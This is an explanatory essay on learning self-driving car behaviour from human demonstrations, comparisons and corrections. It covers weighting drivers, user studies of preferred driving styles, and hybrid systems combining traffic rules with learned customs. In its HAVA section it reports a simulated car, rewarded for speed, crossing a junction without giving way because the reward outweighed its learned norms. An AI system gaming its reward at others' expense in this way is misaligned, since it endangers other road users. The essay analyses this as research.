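Recording traffic in proportion to distance gives the most influence to the people who drive the most. Suppose a town has 90 drivers like A, who each cover 5,000 km a year and usually carry one passenger, and ten like B, who each cover 40,000 km a year and travel alone. If everyone meets slow lorries equally often per kilometre, the results depend on how the engineer counts.

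| Each counts equally | Weight of drivers like B | Squeezes in the pooled data | Manoeuvre with the best average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilometre driven | 47% | 42% | Wide gap |
| Kilometre travelled by a person | 31% | 29% | Wide gap |
| Driver | 10% | 11% | Stay behind |

A tenth of the drivers are like B, but they have nearly half the influence when the engineer counts kilometres. Counting recorded minutes would favour slow drivers, since 100 km takes 75 minutes at 80 km/h and 55 minutes at 110. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same point about human feedback. Pooling many people's comparisons doesn't recover a neutral "human preference", because the result depends partly on how the researcher sampled them.

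Weighting drivers by the kilometres they drive is sensible for predicting traffic, because a car on the motorway is more likely to meet someone who drives there every day. When the aim is to decide how the car itself should drive, frequent drivers can claim more experience, but it isn't obvious that someone who drives eight times as far deserves eight times the weight.

Giving each driver equal weight satisfies anonymity, which *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) mentions as a standard aim in social choice. Anonymity means that the outcome doesn't change if two people swap preferences. Weighting drivers by kilometres driven violates anonymity, because the result would change if someone who drives a lot swapped preferences with someone who drives little. However, equal weighting requires the engineer to know who drove in each demonstration, and the estimates for people who seldom drive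 will be less reliable.

Counting every resident equally would include people who don't drive and so gave no demonstrations. The engineer would have to find out what they want another way.

Weighting each driver by the number of passengers she carries seems appropriate for a robotaxi, since passengers are the people who will ride in it. But the recordings show only how she drives, so this weighting assumes that her passengers all like her driving.

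### Arguments for and against averaging

A privately owned car can use its owner's reward, so there may be no need to combine people's preferences when only comfort is at stake. A robotaxi that can't identify its passenger needs a common setting, as does a new car that hasn't yet learned about its owner.

The usual argument for averaging is that it maximises people's total satisfaction. With one driver like A and one like B, the wide gap has the highest average reward. It gives A 0.9 units less reward than A's first choice, and B 2.0 less than B's. Staying behind would give B 4.5 less than B's first choice, and squeezing through would give A 3.3 less than A's.

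This calculation assumes that a unit of reward means the same for both drivers, which IRL can't establish. If B made the same trade-offs twice as consistently, her fitted weights would be −2.0 and −1.0, and the average would favour squeezing through. Averaging the fitted rewards therefore gives more consistent drivers more influence, even if they don't care more about the outcome.

Ranking the manoeuvres instead doesn't help here, because A and B rank the three in opposite orders, so they all tie. The engineer could rescale each driver's reward so that the driver's best manoeuvre scores 1 and the worst scores 0. The wide gap would then score highest overall however consistent B was, but only because the engineer had assumed that both drivers have the same amount at stake.

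*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) identifies the same difficulty and uses the time people take to choose as evidence of how strong their preferences are. A driver's hesitation before pulling out might be similar evidence, though she could also be waiting for a van to pass.

An average reward can also hide how badly some people do. Halpern and colleagues compare an option worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but multiplying people's rewards instead of adding them favours the first option. A developer who wants to avoid making some passengers very uncomfortable has reason to prefer a rule like this.

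Combining demonstrations can repeatedly disadvantage the same minority of drivers. In the example town, giving each driver equal weight makes the car stay behind every lorry, which is the worst result for the ten drivers like B. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier research showing that majority voting on labels can under-represent some sociodemographic groups. If older drivers prefer larger gaps and are few in the data, a common setting may suit them badly on every ride.

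People who know that a car will use the average can also exaggerate. Suppose three drivers want following gaps of 1, 2 and 3 seconds, so the average is 2. If the most cautious driver demonstrates a gap of 6 seconds, the average becomes 3, which is the gap she wanted. The median, or middle value, would stay at 2 seconds however much she exaggerated, but it would also stay at 2 if she really did need 6 seconds to feel safe.

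## Testing whether passengers want to be driven as they drive

Every way of combining demonstrations treats a person's driving as evidence of how she wants a car to drive. Researchers can test this assumption by recording how people drive, letting them ride in cars that drive in several styles, and asking which style they prefer.

### Fifteen students and their own driving in disguise

Basu and colleagues recruited 15 graduate and undergraduate students, most of them aged 18 to 24, with an average of five and a half years' driving experience. Each student drove a 9.6-mile (15 km) simulated route, using a steering wheel and pedals in front of a projection screen. On a later date, they returned as passengers and rode through parts of the same route in four styles: their own, another participant's, and an aggressive and a defensive style that the researchers had created by demonstration.

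The students did not know that any of the styles was theirs. In pilot tests, some people had recognised their own driving from habits the simulator caused, such as stopping early because the brake was stiff. To prevent this, the researchers changed the scenery and the other cars, shuffled the tasks and the styles, and smoothed out some of the students' side-to-side wobble on the expressway. The smoothing did not change the distances the students had chosen to keep from other cars.

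There were four test tasks:

1. Overtake a car that slows down, then return to the right-hand lane.
2. Change lanes around a slow car while another approaches fast, then merge back into a steady stream of traffic.
3. Stop at a red light, then turn left on green.
4. Turn right on green without stopping.

After each task, the students rated every style from 1 to 7 for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The researchers also gave each style a defensiveness score by putting measured features, such as following distance and turning speed, on a common scale and averaging them.

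Nine of the 15 students preferred a style other than their own on at least one task. Overall, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012; if there were no real difference, one this large would appear by chance in about one study in 80).

On each task, between 46% and 67% of the students failed to pick out their own style as the most similar to their driving. Perceived and actual defensiveness had a correlation of only 0.40, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. One student, riding in a copy of their own driving, complained that the car "gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably". The style students preferred correlated more strongly, at 0.86, with the style they thought was theirs, and on each task at least 80% chose the same style for both.

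Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they *think* they drive. This would explain why the demonstrator assumption seems natural. People who say "I want it to drive like me" are sincere, but they don't have their recorded driving in mind.

### What fifteen students can establish

The main result is less certain than it would seem from its p-value, because the roughly 60 comparisons in the test came from only 15 people, about four each. If a student who wants a gentler car on one task tends to want it on the others too, these comparisons provide less information than comparisons from 60 separate people would. With a modest correlation of 0.25 between one person's answers, the test statistic would fall from 2.58 to about 1.95, just below the usual threshold for significance. Students also contributed an extra comparison each time they gave two styles the same highest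 rating.

Nine of the 15 students preferred another style at least once, but six apparently never did. Someone choosing at random among four styles would pick her own on all four tasks about once in 256 attempts. Ties raise those odds, but six students is still far more than chance would produce. For these six, the demonstrator assumption may have worked quite well.

The choice of styles also matters. Zero on the defensiveness scale appears to represent the average student. On the first task, the aggressive car scored −0.77 and the "defensive" car −0.22, so both were more aggressive than the average student. A student who wanted a gentler ride had no such option, except perhaps another student's driving, and the average choice was more aggressive than the students' own style.

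The difference was significant only on the second and third tasks. On the third, the two reference cars scored −1.82 and 0.77, so random choices would have moved the average towards aggressive driving. The students chose more defensive driving anyway, which is good evidence of a real preference. But the fourth task offered much the same range and showed no significant difference. People may care less about how a car takes a right turn on green than about how it stops at a junction or cuts in front of faster traffic.

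The correlation of 0.86 has another possible explanation. The students rated preference and similarity in the same interview, straight after the ride. They may have liked a style because it seemed like theirs, or they may have decided it was theirs because they liked it, since most people prefer to think of themselves as good drivers. Researchers could test this by telling passengers which ride was in their own style, sometimes falsely, and seeing whether the label changed how much they liked the ride.

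The recognition result is also less striking than it sounds, because the students did better than random guessing, which would be wrong 75% of the time with four styles.

### A survey, a moving simulator and studies that disagree

A Florida Atlantic University survey addressed the same question without any driving. Insurance Journal's *Users Want Self-Driving Vehicles That Drive Like They Do, Sort of* (2021) reports that Jamie Craig and Mehrdad Nojoumian put 46 questions to 352 people about how they drive, including their speed, following distance and overtaking, and how they would expect a self-driving car to do the same. Most people wanted a less aggressive version of their own driving, but those who at least somewhat trusted AI and self-driving cars wanted a car that matched it.

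The survey is much larger than the simulator study, but its respondents didn't ride in a car or a simulator. It compares an imagined car with people's descriptions of their own driving, which Basu and colleagues found to be unreliable. If a man drives one second behind the car ahead but believes he leaves two, and asks for a car slightly more cautious than himself, a car trained on recordings of his driving will leave less than half the gap he wants.

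The two studies don't quite agree. The students mostly preferred the style they thought was theirs, while most of the survey's respondents wanted a gentler style than the one they thought was theirs. This could be because the simulator offered only four styles. A student who wanted a car to drive slightly more gently than she does might have found that the same style was closest to both her own driving and the driving she wanted.

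Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, came closer to repeating the original experiment, with better equipment. They used a full car cabin on a moving platform, which lets people feel the car accelerate and lean. Ten of the 42 participants dropped out with motion sickness. The other 32 drove a digital copy of a German country road, five kilometres long with more than 30 curves and four oncoming lorries. The researchers told them the drive was for getting to know the route, and secretly recorded their steering. The car controlled its own speed throughout, so the experiment tested only how people wanted it to steer.

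The participants then rode in four styles, each in clear weather and in rain. "Passive" steering cut corners slightly and moved away from oncoming lorries. "Rail" kept to the centre of the lane, and "sportive" cut corners more and allowed higher sideways acceleration. The researchers took the passive and sportive settings from the gentler and livelier ends of real people's driving in an earlier study. The fourth style exactly replayed the participant's own steering.

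| Style | Satisfaction (out of 10) | Comfort (out of 10) | Trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 8.34 | 8.40 | 3.95 |
| Rail | 7.94 | 7.92 | 3.89 |
| Own steering, replayed | 6.96 | 7.06 | 3.55 |
| Sportive | 5.73 | 5.80 | 3.04 |

The passive style did better than the replay on all three measures, by statistically significant margins. At the end, only 18% of passengers said they had clearly recognised their own driving, and 23% had noticed no similarity.

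This agrees with the earlier finding that people prefer something gentler than their own driving, but an exact replay is a harsh test. Half the participants had never used a driving simulator, and they made the first recording after 15 minutes of practice. The replay included every late correction and wobble, while the passive controller steered smoothly, so people may have disliked their mistakes rather than their habits. The smoothing in the student experiment reduced this problem. A future study could reduce it further by measuring how much each person cuts corners and having a steady controller do the same.

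Other studies have found that people prefer their own driving style. Haselberger and colleagues cite four studies that support this preference, two that contradict it, and two in which it depended on age. By contrast, the opening of *Should my automated car drive as I do?* describes studies as converging on the benefits of imitating the driver. The paper itself examines whether those benefits vary with trust and the weather.

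Differences in study design probably explain some of the disagreement. "Own style" can mean a replay of the person's driving, a smoothed replay, a few fitted settings or the person's own description. The alternatives also vary, and a person's own driving will look better beside a jerky controller than beside a smooth one. Some studies test steering on country roads, while others test following distance on motorways. Participants also answer different questions, and someone can feel safest in one car but prefer another for getting to work.

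A University of Michigan study shows that the answer depends on how the question is worded. Newman's *What humans want, in an automated vehicle* reports that more than 440 drivers watched videos from the front seat of an automated car and rated its "personality" and how safe they felt. People who scored low on agreeableness, conscientiousness or emotional stability still felt safer in a car that seemed to have those traits. This counts against the idea that passengers simply want a car that matches them, but the result is about safety, not overall preference. It may also have the same problem as the students' ratings, since passengers could have called the car agreeable because they felt safe.

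People could plausibly want to be driven differently from how they drive, partly because a driver knows when she is about to brake and her passenger doesn't. Basu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred lower speeds when they were not in control. If control is the main reason, the preference should change as people learn what to expect from a car. The survey's result for people who trust the technology fits this. So does *Investigating Users' Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation* (Sajednia, Akash and colleagues, 2022), a simulator study of cars that steer and control their speed under human supervision. In that study, trust and the traffic scenario both helped to predict which style people preferred. Both results are correlations, and neither study followed the same people for months.

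On this evidence, an engineer shouldn't assume that a recording shows how its driver wants to be driven. Making every car more defensive than its owner isn't a safe rule either, because six students seemed content with their own style and the effect varied between manoeuvres. *MAVERIC* (2023) describes a model that can drive more or less aggressively than its user, so the user's recordings can serve as a starting point. The engineer still has to find out how far to depart from them, and in which situations.

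### Asking passengers to compare rides

One way to find out how a passenger wants to be driven is to show her two rides and ask which she prefers. She doesn't have to be able to drive in the style she wants or rate it numerically. Basu adopted this approach in later work, after concluding that demonstrations could not provide the preferences she was looking for.

The usual choice model applies the formula for ranked drives to this passenger's rewards for two rides, R_A and R_B. The probability that she prefers ride A is exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)).

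The lorry driver's fitted weights were −0.313 per second of delay and −1.163 per unit of closeness. Suppose that, as a passenger, she either keeps those weights or minds closeness twice as much, and that the engineer initially thinks the two equally likely. The engineer shows her one ride that stays behind the lorry (6 seconds of delay, no closeness) and one that overtakes with a wide gap (3 seconds of delay, 1 unit of closeness).

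| Her weights as a passenger | Reward for staying | Reward for overtaking | Chance that she prefers staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as when driving | −1.88 | −2.10 | 56% |
| Twice the dislike of closeness | −1.88 | −3.27 | 80% |

She prefers staying. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she minds closeness twice as much is now

0.5 × 0.80 / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.56) = 0.59

One answer has raised the engineer's probability from 50% to 59%. Four such answers in a row would raise it to 81%, if each were independent evidence. A real program would consider many possible sets of weights at once, but would update the probability of each in the same way.

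How much an answer reveals depends on the question. If the engineer had asked the passenger to choose between the wide gap and squeezing through, she would probably have chosen the wide gap under either set of weights, and her answer would have raised the probability only to 55%. Programs therefore look for pairs of options for which the remaining sets of weights predict different choices.

A comparison still gives much less information than an hour of recorded driving, so Basu also asks passengers why they prefer one ride to another. If a passenger says that the other car cut in too closely, the program can adjust the weight on closeness without having to work out whether she was reacting to the speed. In simulations and user studies, Basu found that adding these questions let the program learn people's driving preferences more accurately than comparisons alone. She also developed questions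 for preferences that change with the surroundings, since people may want a gentler car at a junction but not on a right turn.

*Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (2025) reduces the number of questions a new user has to answer by starting from other people's driving. The researchers recorded 22 laps of a 2.4 km handling track by advanced drivers instructed to drive either comfortably or quickly. From four of the five resulting styles, they built a model that scored different settings of an automated car. They tried five values for each setting, which gave more than 4.8 million possible pairs, and kept the 243 pairs with the largest differences in score. They used these pairs as ready-made answers before asking the new user any questions.

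In a simulation, the fifth recorded style stood in for that user. The test therefore shows how well the method works for a different driver, but not for a person who wants to be driven differently from how she drives. The starting answers also reintroduce a weak form of the demonstrator assumption, since they come from how people drove. This is less of a problem than in IRL because a real passenger's answers can override them.

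Another method is to let people adjust the automated car's driving style themselves. In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2026), Shah, Weber and Luedtke of the German Aerospace Center had 14 people drive in a simulator and then adjust an automated car's settings through a graphical display. They write that earlier studies had shown people settling on stable preferences in this way, but not whether the chosen settings matched their manual driving. Comparing the two directly avoids the problem of having only four styles to choose from. However, people have to understand the settings, and "sideways acceleration in curves" is harder to judge from a display than by feeling it in the car.

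### Learning from corrections while the car drives

People who use driver assistance already show what they dislike about it by pressing a pedal. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns from these corrections. Most of the researchers work for Porsche. They started with a system like one already in production, which controls the car's speed while the driver steers. It uses a map to slow down for curves and lower speed limits, and its standard version never exceeds the limit.

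Corrections show what a driver wants from an automated system better than demonstrations of her own driving do, because she makes them while the system is running. But they are a poor measure of the speed she wants, because she presses the pedal only after noticing that something is wrong, and then tends to overreact.

The algorithm allows for both problems. Suppose the car is holding 50 km/h, and the driver presses the accelerator between 420 and 500 metres along the road, reaching 60. The algorithm does the following:

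1. **It stretches the correction backwards.** A point at distance d moves to d − 0.5 × (500 − d). The start moves from 420 to 380 metres, a point at 460 moves to 440, and the end stays at 500. The start can move back by at most three seconds' worth of driving, and by less near sharp curves.
2. It removes any jump in speed. If the car was going 4 km/h faster at 380 metres than at 420, the algorithm adds 4 km/h at the start of the stretched section and reduces this addition steadily to zero by the end.
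3. It averages the result with the system's own speed. Where the driver's speed is 60 km/h and the system's is 50, the new speed is 55.
4. It smooths the new speeds and uses them as the starting point on the next drive.

If the driver accelerates to 60 again next time, the algorithm averages 55 and 60 to get 57.5. If she doesn't press the pedal, the speed stays at 55. It takes repeated drives to tell whether she wanted 60 or overshot, because a single press could mean either. When she changes the set speed with a lever instead, the algorithm adopts the change in full, presumably because choosing a number is more deliberate than pressing a pedal.

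This approach is simpler than IRL because it infers no reward and learns only the speed at each place on a known route. The researchers chose it because an earlier study of the same system found that drivers intervene consistently at particular places, such as a few curves on the way to work, but not at similar places elsewhere. The drawback is that nothing the car learns on one road helps it on another.

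Forty-three people tested the system in a moving simulator, on a 4.5 km country road that took about three and a half minutes to drive. Each person drove twice with the standard system, correcting it whenever they liked, and a third time without correcting it. They then did the same with the learning system, which began with the corrections from their second drive. After each set of three drives, they filled in questionnaires.

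| Measure | Standard system | Learning system |
|---|---|---|
| Overall satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with its speed (1 to 5) | 3.06 | 4.14 |
| Driving time with any intervention | 54.68% | 22.97% |
| Driving time with a pedal intervention | 22.32% | 12.04% |
| Driving time with a changed set speed | 39.76% | 12.42% |

Forty of the 43 gave the learning system a higher score for its speed, and 34 gave it a higher score overall. Several of those who preferred the standard system overall liked the learning system's speeds but disliked that it didn't explain them. The display might show 70 km/h while the car drove at a different speed because of a correction on an earlier drive.

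The fall in interventions exaggerates how much better the system inferred drivers' preferences. The standard system didn't save changes to the set speed, so a driver who wanted an extra 5 km/h had to ask for it on each drive, and the researchers counted all the time the change was in force as intervention. The learning system saved the changes, and the researchers counted only new ones. Saving drivers the trouble is a real improvement, but simply storing their changes would have achieved it. The pedal figure, which fell by nearly half, is better evidence.

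Everyone used the standard system first, because the learning system needed their corrections. By the later drives, they knew the road and the simulator better. They had also heard that the systems adjusted to their preferences in some way, which may have made them look for an improvement in the second system.

The researchers recruited participants internally, from various departments, and accepted only regular users of driver assistance. These participants may understand the controls unusually well, be more patient with a prototype or want a colleague's project to succeed. The sample excluded customers who tried assistance once, disliked it and turned it off, although they may have the most to gain from a system that adapts. Because the same people rated both systems, the recruitment matters less for the comparison between them than for the satisfaction scores themselves.

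Schwager and colleagues also did not compare their system with one that copied each person's manual driving. They showed that a car can please people more by learning from their corrections than by ignoring them, but not whether it would please them more than one that copied their own driving.

A missing correction is also ambiguous. The algorithm leaves the speed unchanged wherever the driver does nothing, but she may be content, distracted or tired of correcting it. The system also learned from accidental presses, and people found the resulting changes irritating to undo. The researchers suggest classifying the corrections and learning only from those that recur over several drives. That would not help a passenger in a robotaxi, who has no pedals and would need another way to object.

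### New systems that still aim for resemblance

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume in *STAGE* that people would expect an automated car to drive much as they do themselves. The user sets a slider from −1 (conservative) to 1 (aggressive), and a neural network trained by imitation drives in that style. The system learns what the slider means from pairs of recorded moments, using the same formula as for passengers' preferences.

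In STAGE, however, the formula gives the probability that one moment is *more aggressive* than another, not that anybody prefers it. The comparisons come from a hand-written rule, not from people. The rule scores each moment, giving more points for speed and use of the accelerator and, when another vehicle is within 20 metres, for being close to it and for moving away from the lane line. "Preference learning" here is a way to build a smooth control, and the user still has to find the setting she wants.

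In 20 simulated scenarios, STAGE safely completed an average of 92.1% of the distance, compared with 83.4% for the best competitor. Liu and colleagues also had STAGE copy the changing style of a recorded human drive, and it matched that style more closely than a version with three fixed styles did. They measured the style of both drives with STAGE's own scoring, so the result shows that the slider works consistently, but not that a person would notice the resemblance. Nobody rated the rides as a passenger. The researchers acknowledge that one setting can seem timid at a junction and bold on a straight road, so a user might have to keep adjusting it.

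The slider is more useful than the reasoning behind it, because a passenger who wants the car to drive more gently than she does can move the slider to the left.

In *Drive My Way*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) combine a driver's habits with what she says she wants at the moment. They recorded 30 people driving through 20 simulated scenarios and had each fill in a questionnaire about their background and driving. They trained a neural network to connect the questionnaires with the recordings. They then trained the driving policy with a reward for acting like the recorded driver, so its long-term "preference" is just the driver's habits.

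The user can also give instructions such as "I'm in a rush". A large language model translates these into proposed weights for safety, efficiency and comfort, a preferred speed, and limits on risk and jerkiness, which experts review. This part learns from what a person asks for and doesn't assume that she wants her usual style. On a public set of simulated tests, aggressive instructions raised the average speed from 6.2 to 7.7 metres per second compared with conservative ones, but reduced the share of routes completed successfully from 71.6% to 67.4%.

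To test the long-term part, ten evaluators compared drivers' own recordings with the system's imitations and rated their similarity from 1 to 10. The average scores for four drivers, including two whose driving the system had not trained on, ranged from 7.8 to 8.7. A competing method scored between 3.5 and 6.2. The ratings are good evidence that the imitations resemble the drivers' own driving, but they don't show whether the drivers would enjoy being driven that way.

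Five evaluators also watched short clips of the system following instructions and scored each clip for how well it matched the instruction, for efficiency, comfort and smoothness, and for how safe it seemed. Two of the five scored the conservative drives higher than the aggressive ones in all four types of scene, and the other three did the reverse in all four. Since they were all rating the same system, the scores probably reflect their own tastes as well as how well it followed instructions. A personalised car needs to learn that difference in taste, but the researchers did not ask the evaluators how they drive or which car they would choose to ride in.

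## Giving weight to other road users and the law

Even if IRL infers a driver's preferences perfectly, and she wants the car to drive the same way when she is a passenger, a car that follows those preferences can still make other people brake, wait or step back onto the kerb. Many of these people, such as children, never demonstrate any driving.

### Six seconds for the driver, eight for the people behind

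Suppose a driver can save 6 seconds by squeezing into a gap. Four people in the cars behind then have to brake, and each loses 2 seconds. If nobody is in danger and she counts a second of someone else's time as 0.2 of a second of her own, the squeeze is worth

6 − 0.2 × 8 = 4.4

seconds to her, so she will usually do it. If she gave their time the same weight as her own, it would be worth 6 − 8 = −2, and she would usually wait. The break-even weight is 6/8, or 0.75.

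IRL can recover the 0.2 if the features include other people's delay and the number of people behind varies. Suppose she squeezes in 86% of the time when nobody is behind her and 79% of the time when four people are. In the maximum-entropy model, the log-odds of squeezing in equal the difference in reward between squeezing in and waiting, which is about 1.8 with nobody behind her and 1.32 with four people. Her own 6 seconds account for the 1.8, or 0.3 per second. The other people's 8 seconds reduce it by 0.48, or 0.06 per second, which is 0.2 times as much.

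The weight of 0.2 describes how she treats the people behind her. It is not evidence that their time should count for only a fifth as much as hers, and a thousand more recordings would only make the estimate more precise.

The result also depends on whether the engineer counts people or vehicles. If the vehicle behind is a bus and the 40 people on it lose 2 seconds each, the squeeze is worth 6 − 16 = −10 even to this driver. A model that counts vehicles would treat the bus like a car with one person in it, so the squeeze would be worth 5.6 and the model would pull in.

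With these numbers, the delays would not even out, even though the driver is sometimes the one who squeezes in and sometimes the one who brakes. If 100,000 cars copied her and each did this once a day, their passengers would save 167 hours a day and the people behind would lose 222. Someone who always walks or cycles would never gain the 6 seconds.

If the squeeze also puts a cyclist at risk, the trade is harder to judge than one involving only time, because it is not obvious that any number of saved seconds makes up for the danger. Traffic law usually avoids the comparison by giving one road user priority and requiring the other to give way, even if the other is in a hurry.

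### The case against relying on IRL alone

Some researchers have proposed IRL as a way to teach machines human values in general. Kasenberg (2017), in *AI Ethics*, a post on his website, sets out objections that he, Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz discuss in more detail in a joint paper. He begins with the obvious objection that people don't always do what is right, so a machine can't learn right and wrong from behaviour alone. He doubts that even IRL enthusiasts would dispute this, and puts more weight on three other problems.

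Some driving norms depend on what happened earlier, but a standard reward depends only on the latest action and the situations just before and after it. At an American all-way stop, for example, where every approach has a stop sign, the driver who arrives first generally goes first. Once two cars have stopped at their lines, their positions and speeds don't show which arrived first.

An engineer can add the order of arrival to the description of the situation, but only if she knows that it matters. Kasenberg argues that a machine watching people has no way to determine in advance which parts of the past to include, and that including everything would make the computation impossible in practice. This objection is weaker for driving than for morality in general, because the traffic code lists much of what matters. But if an engineer uses the traffic code to decide what to include, the norms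 are no longer learned from demonstrations alone.

Kasenberg also objects that a reward is tied to the setting where the machine learned it. A reward for motorway driving might weigh gaps and lane changes, but it would have no terms for people walking between the cars in a car park, although the duty not to endanger people is the same in both settings.

His remaining objection is that people may find a reward hard to interpret because it is a set of numbers. The lorry driver's two weights are easy to read, but the parameters of a neural-network reward are not. This makes it difficult to hold anyone accountable. Suppose a car fails to give way and hits a pedestrian. A fitted reward might help explain why the car kept going, but it contains no statement that the car had to stop, so an investigator would have to find that standard elsewhere.

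Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz favour a hybrid approach that gives a machine explicit norms in addition to what it learns from behaviour. Kasenberg has looked for a way to learn from demonstrations and express the result in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order in time. Temporal logic can express rules such as "Do not enter the junction until every car that arrived earlier has left", and a person can check whether such a rule is right.

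Defenders of learning from people can fairly reply that demonstrations contain informal norms that the law leaves out, such as how long to wait before edging forward. Kasenberg accepts this, but objects to using IRL on its own.

The other reply is that people can anticipate a car that drives as they do. In *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019) cite an analysis of Californian incidents in which human drivers rear-ended the automated car in 57% of crashes. They write that many of these crashes happened because the automated car did something the human driver didn't expect, and they conclude that such cars must behave as much like human drivers as possible.

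The 57% would be more persuasive if compared with the figure for ordinary cars, since people rear-end those too. Other road users also need more than predictability. A pedestrian who correctly predicts that no car will stop for her still cannot cross safely.

### Combining written rules with learned customs

Varys, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *HAVA*, built a hybrid of the kind that Kasenberg and his colleagues recommend and compared it with each of its halves. The name stands for Hybrid Approach to Value Alignment. A car learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward for making fast progress, and the system restrains it as follows:

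1. Written rules determine which actions are allowed in each situation. If the car chooses a forbidden action, the system carries out the closest allowed one instead.
2. A neural network trained on examples of driving predicts the range of speeds that drivers would use in that situation.
3. The system scores the car's choice from 0 to 1 by its distance from what the rules allow and from the learned range, using whichever score is worse. In the driving experiment, a speed 0.4 km/h outside the range scored 0.6, and anything 1 km/h or more outside it scored 0.
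4. The car has a "reputation", also between 0 and 1. It falls to the score at once after a violation and recovers slowly while the car behaves well.
5. The reputation changes the reward. At 0.6, a reward of 10 shrinks to 6, and a penalty of −1 grows to −1.4.

The car can therefore break a learned custom and incur a penalty, but it can never break a written rule. Varys and colleagues put safety and legal rules first because they consider them mandatory and customs optional.

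In a traffic simulator test, the car had to cross a busy junction where a vehicle from the side had priority, under a speed limit of 50 km/h. The table compares the full system with a car that had only the rules and one that had only the learned range.

| What restrained the car | Time to cross | How it drove |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 15 s | Legally, but accelerated abruptly to avoid having to wait |
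| Learned range only | About 16 s | Accelerated like the drivers, sped like them, and crossed without giving way |
| Both | 22.5 s | Slowed and waited like the drivers |
| The drivers in the training data | 21.7–22.5 s | Sometimes exceeded the limit, then stopped to give way |

The rule-only car broke no rule in the simulator, yet Varys and colleagues call its driving aggressive and unacceptable, so the law is not a complete guide to considerate driving. The car that learned only from the data copied the drivers' speeding, as one would expect of a system that treats whatever people do as the norm.

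The car learned to speed by imitating the drivers, but imitation doesn't explain its dangerous failure to give way, because the drivers in the data did stop for the other vehicle. The car was also rewarded for speed, and the reward it gained by crossing early evidently outweighed the damage to its reputation and overrode what it had learned from the drivers. The researchers had switched off crash detection and rule enforcement for this test.

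Varys and colleagues also simulated the "drivers", using a standard traffic model set to various top speeds and accelerations, so the learned customs were ranges the researchers had chosen. The experiment shows that the method can combine two sources of norms, but it does not show that recordings of real drivers contain customs worth learning.

The result also depended on how quickly the car regained its reputation, so an engineer who sets this recovery time affects how rudely the car drives. When the car needed only 4 or 15 well-behaved steps, each a tenth of a second long, it crossed in about 20 seconds, faster than any of the drivers. At 45 steps, a statistical test found no difference between the car and the drivers (p = 0.42). In a simpler test on a grid, where custom forbade cutting across a lawn, the short cut scored 86 and the polite route 67 when the reputation recovered in 4 steps.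 The polite route scored best only when recovery took 9 steps or more.

Varys and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot distinguish antisocial but legal behaviour from considerate behaviour. If some drivers leave 15-metre gaps and no rule forbids it, such gaps fall within the learned range and the car incurs no penalty for leaving them. The car also obeys a rule even when breaking it would help everybody. In Wang and colleagues' example, an experienced driver crossed a solid white line to get round a car waiting to turn. A car with a rule against crossing that line would wait and hold up everyone behind it.

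### Putting a number on consideration

The driver who weighs other people's time at 0.2 resembles someone that psychologists would describe by her social value orientation, a measure of how a person divides rewards between herself and others. Schwarting and colleagues use it in a driving model. They write a driver's utility as

cos(φ) × (her own reward) + sin(φ) × (the other driver's reward)

where the angle φ is her orientation. Dividing the sine by the cosine gives the weight she puts on the other person's reward relative to her own. The table applies this to the squeeze that saves 6 seconds and costs others 8, with the results scaled so that a second of the driver's own time counts as 1.

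| Orientation | Angle | Weight on others | Value of the squeeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | −45° | −1 | 14 |
| Egoistic | 0° | 0 | 6 |
| The driver in the example | 11° | 0.2 | 4.4 |
| Break-even | 37° | 0.75 | 0 |
| Prosocial | 45° | 1 | −2 |

A competitive driver gains from other people's delay, so squeezing in is worth more to her than the time it saves. An angle of 90°, which Schwarting and colleagues call altruistic, gives weight only to other people's rewards.

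To estimate a driver's angle, their program predicts how she would drive at each of several angles and finds which prediction comes closest to what she does. The researchers used maximum-entropy IRL to learn the underlying rewards from recordings of US Highway 101, then tested the program's predictions on 92 merges from the same recordings. Their baseline model treated other cars as obstacles that kept to their lanes. Compared with that baseline, assuming that all drivers were egoistic but reacted to one another reduced the squared error in position by 5%. Choosing the best fixed angle for each merge reduced it by 18%, and updating the estimate during the merge reduced it by 25%.

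Most of that improvement came from allowing drivers to care about each other to different degrees, so the angle is useful for prediction. It is less clear that it measures how considerate a driver is. In one merge, a driver appeared egoistic while she kept the gap closed, more prosocial three seconds later when she dropped back, and egoistic again once the other car was in. She may have made room out of kindness or to avoid a collision.

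Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers they merged in front of (p < 0.002). A driver whose lane is about to end has to merge, so part of this difference may reflect her position on the road rather than her attitude to other people.

The researchers write that it may be desirable to make a cooperative car prosocial, but they also suggest that the car could become more competitive during merges, because people expect competitiveness there. An engineer can learn from the recordings how competitive merging drivers are, but she still has to decide whether her car should compete too.

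Koev's (2026) master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, makes that decision an explicit setting. Koev starts from the problem of fitting one reward to a mixture of drivers, some of whom yield while others push ahead. A few hostile drivers among many safe ones can also raise the collision rate.

Koev builds on IQ-Learn, an IRL method that learns a value for each action and derives the reward from those values, so it needs no separate reward model. He adds a training term that pulls the reward towards a target. The target combines the car's own progress with the effect of its actions on its neighbours, weighted by an angle that the designer chooses. The car still learns how to steer and brake from all the demonstrators, but the angle influences whether it yields.

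The thesis reports that this steered the learned policy towards the chosen behaviour in two grid worlds and a simulated junction. Koev lists as limitations that the demonstrators were synthetic and that he wrote the two parts of the target by hand. He also discusses a trade-off between matching the chosen angle and driving competently.

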